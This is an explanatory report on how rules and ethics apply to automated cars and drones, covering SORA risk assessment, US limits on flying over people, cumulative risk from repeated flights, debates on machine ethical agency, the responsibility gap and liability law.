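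The United States has no federal performance standards for automated driving. In July 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA warned that driverless vehicles were repeatedly interfering with police and other emergency services. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first such standards, according to Streetsblog. The article, an opinion piece, argues that the standards should also cover exceptional situations. Under this proposal, manufacturers would have to list the conditions in which ordinary rules may conflict, and demonstrate what the vehicle does in each one and when it is uncertain. This would force a manufacturer to reveal the vehicle's default behavior, though it would not settle who should bear the risk in a crash.

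| Rules | Requirement when harm is unavoidable |
|---|---|
| Germany, section 1e | Life has priority over other interests; no weighting of lives by personal characteristics |
| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting by personal characteristics; people outside must not rank below people inside |
| UN, automated lane keeping | Swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking |
| Britain, 2024 Act | None in the Act |
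| United States, federal | None |

### How SORA works

European drone rules divide flights into three categories by risk. In the open category, small drones must stay in the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds, and the operator needs no risk assessment. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, under rules much like those for conventional aviation. The specific category lies between them, and an operator must assess the risk of the planned flights to get permission. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, the group of aviation authorities behind the critical-area model.

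The main steps are:

1. The operator finds the intrinsic ground-risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. In the current version, SORA 2.5, a drone up to 1 metre across is in class 2 over fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The class rises by one for each tenfold increase in density, and usually by one for each larger size of drone.
2. The operator lowers the class with mitigations, such as a parachute, flying when few people are outside, or evidence that roofs will protect them. Each reduction of one class stands for about a tenfold reduction in risk.
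3. The operator finds the air-risk class, which reflects the chance of meeting a manned aircraft, and can lower it by restricting where and when the drone flies.
4. The two classes together give an assurance level from I to VI. If the final ground-risk class is above 7, the flight needs the certified category.
5. The assurance level determines how strictly the operator must prove a list of safety objectives, covering matters such as design, maintenance and crew training.

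EASA gives the example of a drone 3.4 metres across. By size alone, it belongs in the column for drones of up to 8 metres, for which SORA assumes a critical area of 650 square metres. An operator who calculates that this drone's critical area is only 62 square metres may use the column for drones of up to 3 metres instead.

Suppose this drone flies over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Its size alone would put it in class 7, but using the calculated area lowers this to 6. If the operator gets a one-class reduction for a parachute and another for the shelter that roofs provide, the final class is 4. With little other air traffic, the assurance level is III, which corresponds to losing control about once in 1,000 flight hours.

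The numerical target appears when we multiply these figures. There are 0.002 people per square metre, so a crash would hit 0.002 × 62 = 0.124 people on average without the mitigations. Two tenfold reductions leave 0.00124. If everyone still affected dies, the expected number of deaths is:

0.00124 × 0.001 = 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

This is close to JARUS's target of one death per million flight hours. The classes are broad, so the same calculation can give about three times the target at the top of a density band. The mitigations are also approximate. If roofs protect only half the people in the suburb instead of nine-tenths, the expected deaths are five times higher, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

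An operator at level III provides evidence that it has met the safety objectives and does not have to fly thousands of hours to measure its failure rate. The method assumes that meeting the objectives makes failures rare enough. The target is therefore a basis for the requirements and does not measure how many people drones actually kill.

JARUS guidance for certified drones sets a maximum rate for catastrophic failures of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, depending on the aircraft's type and complexity. Catastrophic failures include any that could kill even one person. The equivalent standards for conventional aircraft use "catastrophic" only for failures that kill several people.

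### American limits on flying over people

The United States regulates small drones over people mainly by how badly they could hurt someone. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules has four categories:

- Category 1 covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) with no exposed rotors that could cut skin.
- Category 2 covers drones that would injure a person less severely than a blow from a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. It also bans exposed rotors that could cut skin.
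- Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds, about 34 joules. These drones may not fly over open-air gatherings, and they may stay above other people only at closed sites where everybody knows about the flight.
- Category 4 covers drones that hold an airworthiness certificate.

The limit applies to the injury a drone causes, so a drone that bends or breaks on impact may carry more than 15 joules and still qualify for Category 2. The Phantom III in the earlier simulations hit the ground with about 196 joules. To qualify, it would have to cause less injury than a rigid object transferring about one-thirteenth of that energy. Category 1 has no energy limit, so a 250-gram drone flying at 15 metres per second is light enough to qualify even though it carries about 28 joules.

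In this report's terms, the energy limits restrict harm, while SORA's target restricts risk. A drone that barely meets the Category 2 limit qualifies even if it crashes often, as long as the operator follows the other rules. SORA would allow a drone that is certain to kill anyone it hits, as long as it crashes rarely enough and flies over few enough people.

Part 107 also requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025, the agency proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Smaller fleets could operate with a permit, while larger ones would need a certificate and be overseen more closely. Routine deliveries beyond the pilot's sight would put many more flights over the same homes, so the total risk to the people below would matter more.

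### Many safe flights over the same street

Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020), in *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, criticised both European and American regulators for ignoring this total. Working at Delft University of Technology, they proposed measuring the risk over a year instead of for each flight. For a person who is always at one place outdoors, the annual risk is:

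R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ)

R₁ is the chance that the first flight kills the person, R₂ is the chance that the second flight does, and so on for all n flights in the year. Each bracket is the chance of surviving one flight, so their product is the chance of surviving all of them. When the risks per flight are tiny, R is almost exactly their sum.

For comparison, the Netherlands limits this kind of risk to one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations. The limit applies to the combined risk from all planes that use an airport, because residents are exposed to all of them.

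The first drone in the section on falling drones shows how the two kinds of limit can give different results. It crashes once in 10,000 hours and, over its suburb, causes 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, less than a third of the SORA target. Suppose it follows a fixed route at 54 kilometres per hour and is equally likely to crash anywhere in a strip 100 metres wide.

The chance of crashing on any given metre of the route is 10⁻⁴/54,000. Spreading this across the 100-metre width and multiplying by the critical area (10 square metres) and the chance of death (0.3) gives the risk to a person below from one flight:

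(10⁻⁴/54,000) × (10/100) × 0.3 = 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹

| Flights a day | Annual risk to a person outdoors below the route |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 49 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 500 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The risk reaches the Dutch limit at 49 flights a day and is about ten times the limit at 500, although each flight is as safe as before. Ten companies could each fly 50 times a day along the same route and still pass their own assessments. The calculation overstates the danger to real residents, who spend much of their time indoors, but their risk would still grow with the number of flights.

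A limit per flight hour is reasonable because more flights usually bring more benefit, and it would be odd to call one company's delivery unsafe only because a rival flew the same route that morning. But an hourly limit doesn't cap the total risk to people living along the route, who may bear most of the risk while the parcels go to customers at the end of it.

Jiang and colleagues also found that SORA was qualitative, even though JARUS had based it on equations for risk. SORA 2.5 partly addresses this by replacing descriptions of population density with numbers, which EASA describes as the main change in the ground-risk assessment. The criticism about accumulation still applies, because the operator's calculation uses the drone's size and speed and the density of people below, but not how often the drone will fly.

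One American method in the Delft comparison partly accounts for the number of flights. For riskier flights in uncontrolled airspace, the FAA rated how many times a year an operation was likely to cause a given kind of accident. That number rises as an operator flies more, but it leaves out accidents caused by other companies on the same route. The fleet thresholds in the Part 108 proposal have the same gap, since ten small fleets can expose a street to as many flights as one large one.

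To limit the total, a body such as an aviation authority or a city would have to record every operator's flights over each neighbourhood and decide who may use the remaining allowance, which an individual operator cannot do. It would also have to decide whether new companies should get a share or the first to arrive may use it all.

The Delft comparison also shows that SORA did not count people killed on the ground by falling wreckage after a drone hits a manned aircraft. Of the methods compared, only the FAA's method for controlled airspace counted these deaths, and it also counted deaths on board.

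### A limit before the flight or a rule for the emergency

Before a drone takes off, SORA limits the number of deaths expected from the flight, but a drone that loses power can still have a choice of places to crash. The ground-risk class describes the whole area below the flight, so it does not determine whether the drone should head for a car park or a lawn. Software such as Safe2Ditch can choose among emergency sites, but SORA's numerical target does not specify how it should choose.

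Section 1e, by contrast, restricts how a car may choose in an emergency but doesn't limit how many people the car may be expected to injure in an hour or a year. A manufacturer could give every life equal weight and still build a car that drives too close to cyclists. The EU's suggested figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would help to detect this, but because it is an average over all driving, a low risk to everybody else could mask a high risk to cyclists. A maximum acceptable risk for each person would address that, but none of these car rules sets one.

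The drone rules contain little about equal treatment. EASA's guidelines on critical area, for example, do not count a kindergarten for more than an industrial site. German law would not let a car give a child's life more weight than an adult's in an unavoidable crash. SORA has no such ban, perhaps because an operator usually knows only how many people are below, not who they are. A drone that checks a landing site with its camera may be able to tell children from adults, so regulators will need to decide whether it may use that information.

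A limit on expected deaths also treats one accident that kills 100 people as equal to 100 accidents that each kill one. Some countries reject this for hazardous installations. They limit the chance of an accident that kills at least n people to:

C/n^α

C sets the overall strictness, and α sets how much rarer large accidents must be. Jiang and colleagues report that Britain uses an α of 1, so an accident that kills ten people must be ten times rarer than one that kills one person. The Netherlands uses an α of 2, so the same accident must be a hundred times rarer. A regulator that applied the Dutch version to drones would be much stricter about flights over a full stadium than about flights over scattered houses, even if the expected number of deaths was the same.

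## Is the machine making the ethical judgement, and who answers for it?

Section 1e places duties on the manufacturer that designs a car, and SORA places them on the operator that plans a drone flight. But nobody is at the controls when the car swerves or the drone picks a landing site, so an injured person may reasonably ask who made the decision. Some philosophers think it was made entirely by the people who wrote the software and the rules. Others think a machine does part of the judging when it applies general principles to a case those people never considered.

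### Four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
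- An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information, applies general principles to different situations and can settle conflicts between them.
- A full ethical agent also has features such as consciousness and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

Automatic emergency braking is an implicit agent, like the aircraft collision warnings that Moor gives as an example. The Munich planner fits much of Moor's description of an explicit agent, because it estimates harm to each person and applies the same ethical principles to any traffic scene. The ranked-duties drone also fits much of that description when it compares emergency plans by the wrongs they risk. In ordinary flight, however, it follows plans that its programmers have already made safe, so it is an implicit agent most of the time. Moor allows for such mixtures and writes that the difference between implicit and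 explicit agents may sometimes be "only a matter of degree".

Two 2018 papers, both co-written by the computer scientist Marija Slavkovik, classify the drone differently. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, list its software among explicitly ethical systems. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, cite a 2016 paper by Dennis and colleagues, apparently the one about this drone, as an example of an implicit agent. They argue that a machine that only calculates which outcome scores best is no more capable of explicit ethical agency than a calculator, and by that reasoning the Munich planner is implicit too.

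Dyrkolbotn and colleagues want a test that an observer can apply without inspecting the code. They call a machine explicit if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any other known theory and nobody can guarantee that it will always act ethically. The drone's program could therefore have counted as explicit before Dennis and colleagues verified it and implicit afterwards, with no change to the code. Regulators can learn little from the label about how a machine works, but they can learn what evidence they can ask for. The maker of an implicit agent can offer a proof or a guarantee, while people have to keep observing an explicit agent and revising their predictions.

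Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects Moor's weaker categories altogether and argues that such machines are not agents at all.

### The case for saying that people judged in advance

In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that programming a car for crashes differs from the decision in the trolley problem. In the trolley problem, a bystander alone at a switch has seconds to decide what to do in a single case. Engineers, managers, lawyers and regulators have months to discuss a crash policy together, and it must cover many possible crashes.

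Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, restates two other differences: a car's programmers work with probabilities instead of certain deaths, and legal responsibility matters. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to set aside the question of whether pushing a man off the footbridge would mean going to jail, but a manufacturer can't set aside its legal responsibility.

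Nyholm recounts an example of judging in advance from a 1996 book by the philosopher Frances Kamm. She imagined a self-driving ambulance that somebody must program either to rush dying patients to hospital even if this means hitting pedestrians, or never to hit them. When the ambulance later hits a pedestrian, it carries out a choice its programmers made long before.

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, asks whether everyone's car should have the same "ethics settings". If owners could choose their own settings, they too would be making the ethical judgement in advance.

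Dyrkolbotn and colleagues take the opposing view, arguing that the most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be much use unless whoever follows them can reason about how they apply. A judge, for example, has to decide what a statute means for a case that parliament never discussed. Dennis and Slavkovik prefer implicit agents where possible, because developers can check those agents' ethical choices before release. They consider explicit agents the only option where the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable.

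### A rescuer in the road

Suppose a cyclist has collapsed on an icy street, and a woman runs off the pavement to pull him clear, breaking a traffic rule. An automated car is sliding and cannot stop. It can steer left, with a risk of 0.020 to the rescuer, or right, with a risk of 0.015 to a man standing on the pavement. The developers did not consider rescuers when they gave its planner a responsibility discount like the Munich planner's, which halves the weight of a risk to anyone in the road illegally.

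The discount reduces the rescuer's risk to 0.010, so the car steers towards her. Without the discount, it would have steered towards the man. A ranked-duties agent would also steer towards the rescuer, but for a different reason. Both options risk hitting a person, so they tie on the most serious wrong, but steering towards the man also breaks a rule by mounting the kerb.

Supporters of the advance-judgement view can trace the planner's choice to the developers, who decided that rule-breakers should get less protection and released a car that would apply that decision to situations they had not imagined. That is a good reason to hold them answerable. But they did not decide that a rescuer should bear more risk, and they would probably have rejected the idea if asked.

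The planner did not really judge her case either. A judge would consider the discount's purpose, which is to discourage recklessness, and conclude that it should not apply to someone saving a life. The formula has no step for this. Moor's explicit agents have principles that are "adjusted or interpreted to fit various kinds of situations", but here the planner only applied a principle, without adjusting or interpreting it.

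In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor suggests evaluating a robot by whether it can give persuasive justifications for its decisions. The planner's justification would be that the woman was in the road illegally, which would persuade few people. A machine would do part of the judging if it could recognise a rescue and withhold the discount for that reason. In this example, neither the developers nor the car considered the most important question, which was whether the discount should apply to someone attempting a rescue.

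### Does moral judgement need the right reasons?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think no set of rules could prevent failures like this one. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains their argument about autonomous weapons. They argue that a computer could exercise moral judgement only if somebody could turn moral judgement into a complete set of principles, which nobody can do. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong.

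The rescuer is such a case, but it does not prove that a machine could never handle one. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a programmer need not write down the principles, because a machine could infer them from a large set of examples. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a program, GenEth, that learns a principle for choosing between actions from the judgements of professional ethicists. This weakens the claim that machine ethics is impossible, but the people who choose the examples still influence the result. If none of the examples involved a rescuer, the program might make the same mistake as the planner.

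Purves and his colleagues also object that a machine would not act for the right reasons, even if it always behaved correctly. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war without caring about the people those laws protect. Many of us would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to war, even if we expected no misconduct.

Moor replies to a related objection, that ethics requires consciousness, by pointing out that a chess program plays well without being conscious. It only needs to receive the right information and process it acceptably. For a pedestrian, the same is mostly true of a car, since she is better off if a car avoids her for no moral reason than if a conscientious driver hits her.

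Philosophical Disquisitions gives a hypothetical example in which a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because of slow reactions and poor information, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Insisting on the human would mean accepting four times as many wrong targets. Purves and his colleagues consider their objection a strong reason against using the machines, but they accept that such an advantage could outweigh it.

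They distinguish between mistakes about the facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision and moral mistakes. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman mainly because its software was wrong about where she was, and better moral reasons would not have corrected that error. The car on the icy street had correct information but made a moral mistake. Reasons help in such cases because someone who knows why a rule exists can tell when it no longer makes sense to follow it.

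### Should anyone build moral machines?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins doubt that engineers need to build moral machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examine the usual arguments, including that such machines would prevent harm, earn public trust and reason better than people. They find none of these arguments convincing. A machine that can hurt people needs to be safe, but that doesn't mean it needs to reason about morality. They want developers to stop working towards commercial moral machines until somebody makes a better case for them.

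The argument is clearly right about emergency braking. It is weaker when applied to a planner that chooses how much room to leave a cyclist, because such a planner also needs a rule for dividing risk. However, people can choose that rule and test it before the car is sold, so the example supports careful design more than giving the car the power to reinterpret its principles.

In *Making moral machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly, and that the debate should be about which kinds suit which settings. A car that could decide not to apply a discount to a rescuer might also withhold protection from somebody for a bad reason, and the manufacturer would find it harder to predict when. In this case, removing the discount would be simpler and safer than teaching the car its exceptions.

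### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a machine's behaviour is unpredictable, its programmers did not choose the harm and its users did not control it. The machine itself cannot meaningfully be punished. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing.

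One way to fill the gap would be to blame the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots should be able to interpret and respond to human blame because they will sometimes make mistakes. Moor proposes something more modest, that people can hold a robot causally responsible and repair it. Blame or repair might improve the machine's later behaviour, but would not compensate the rescuer or explain to her why the company had released the car.

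The developers' choices also narrow the responsibility gap. Although they could not foresee the rescuer, they could foresee that their car would meet situations they had not considered. They chose how much to test it, what it should do when uncertain and when to put it on the road. People can hold them accountable for those choices even if no one intended the injury.

In practice, people who had little influence over the design can still be held responsible. Nyholm compares how three companies responded to crashes. Google accepted partial responsibility when its car hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility when a driver using its Autopilot died that year. After an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, Uber offered her family a settlement. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

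### Who should bear the cost

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that making manufacturers fully liable for crashes might discourage them from developing cars that would save lives. Making users responsible for watching the road is fair only if they have a real chance to intervene. Otherwise, they would be blamed for deaths they could not have prevented. Unlike the Uber safety driver, a robotaxi passenger is not paid to watch the road and may not have a brake pedal.

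They prefer to make users pay collectively, through a tax or compulsory insurance. Everyone who uses an automated car exposes others to a small risk, and luck mostly determines whose car is involved in a crash. If a million cars had 20 serious crashes a year costing €400,000 each, the total would be €8 million, or €8 per car. The payment would not imply that any user had done wrong.

A shared fund makes it easier to compensate victims, but it could weaken a manufacturer's reason to fix a bad crash policy. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 reduces this problem. When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

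### When the car chose the lesser harm

German law also separates compensation from blame. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries that its operation causes, whether or not anyone was at fault, with a narrow exception for force majeure. For crashes involving autonomous driving, the Act doubles the usual limit on compensation for deaths and injuries, from €5 million to €10 million per accident. The keeper would be liable even if the car had taken the less harmful course. The rescuer could claim, and so could the man on the pavement if the car had hit him instead. German aviation law has a similar rule for people on the ground injured by a drone.

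A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, but it decides this after the crash, with far more information than the car had. German law generally treats children under ten as not responsible for accidents with motor vehicles. A three-year-old who ran into the road would therefore normally receive full compensation, even though a responsibility discount would have made the car give that child less protection.

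Even a justified choice can create a duty to pay for the damage it causes. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but it made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The case concerned property, so it is only an analogy for a car that injures one person to protect another.

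A claim against the manufacturer raises the harder question of whether the crash policy was defective. Under a new EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A car that weighted lives by age in breach of section 1e would probably be defective.

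It is less clear how a court would rule if a car lawfully chose the smaller of two harms. The manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to protection that causes greater harm to someone else. The rescuer could reply that the harm to her counted as smaller only because of a discount that the public would not expect to apply to her. The planner's records would be important evidence, since they would show that the car estimated her risk at 0.020 but counted it as 0.010.

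Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argued in 2018 that product liability would no longer be adequate for explicit agents, because a bad decision by such a machine does not prove that it was defective. The new directive partly addresses this objection by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Unpredictable behaviour therefore does not automatically excuse the manufacturer.

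### Scoring a trajectory by people's reasons

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed a method to make it easier to see whose interests a car's choice served (*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, 2025). The method is based on a principle called meaningful human control, which has two conditions. It covers the first, tracking, which means that the vehicle's behaviour responds to the reasons of the people it affects. The second, tracing, means that someone can find an informed person who is responsible for that behaviour.

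It gives each trajectory a score:

S = B × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ)

S₁ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory satisfies the first person's reasons, and w₁ is the weight given to that person's view. The weights add up to 1. B is a balance factor, which is 1 when everyone has equal weight and 0 when somebody has none.

Suryana and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 kilometres per hour, on a road with no oncoming traffic and a double solid line that prohibits overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and no car close behind for long. The car could stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

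The shape of the scoring curves helps explain this result. A car 2 metres on the wrong side of the limit still gets e^(−0.2 × 2), or 0.67, from the policymaker at that moment. If it spends a quarter of the trajectory there and the rest in its lane, its average is 0.92. The driver's score falls to 0.37 once the car has followed the cyclist for 5 seconds longer than the driver's patience lasts. The scoring therefore penalises an illegal manoeuvre much less than waiting. A police officer might give any crossing of a solid line a score of 0, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people would see compliance as all or nothing.

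Small changes in the weights can also abruptly change which trajectory the car chooses. The balance factor, which is meant to stop the method from ignoring anyone, does not prevent this. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount and cannot change their order. If the cyclist's weight were 0.001, all the scores would be tiny, but the car would still choose almost as if the cyclist were not there. The paper's worked example also gives a balance of 0.487 for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the printed formula gives 0.404.

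The method is most useful for the record it leaves. An investigator could see that a trajectory scored poorly for the cyclist and well for the driver, and ask the manufacturer to defend the weights behind that choice. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could also infer the weights that might explain a car's behaviour without seeing its source code. This would narrow the possibilities but seldom identify a single set of weights, because many sets lead to the same choice.

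The method does not determine which weights are right, and the researchers wrote the reasons for all three people themselves. In the icy-street example, the method would help the rescuer only if somebody had scored and weighted her reasons. To satisfy the tracing condition, a manufacturer would also have to record who approved the curves and weights, and what those people knew at the time.
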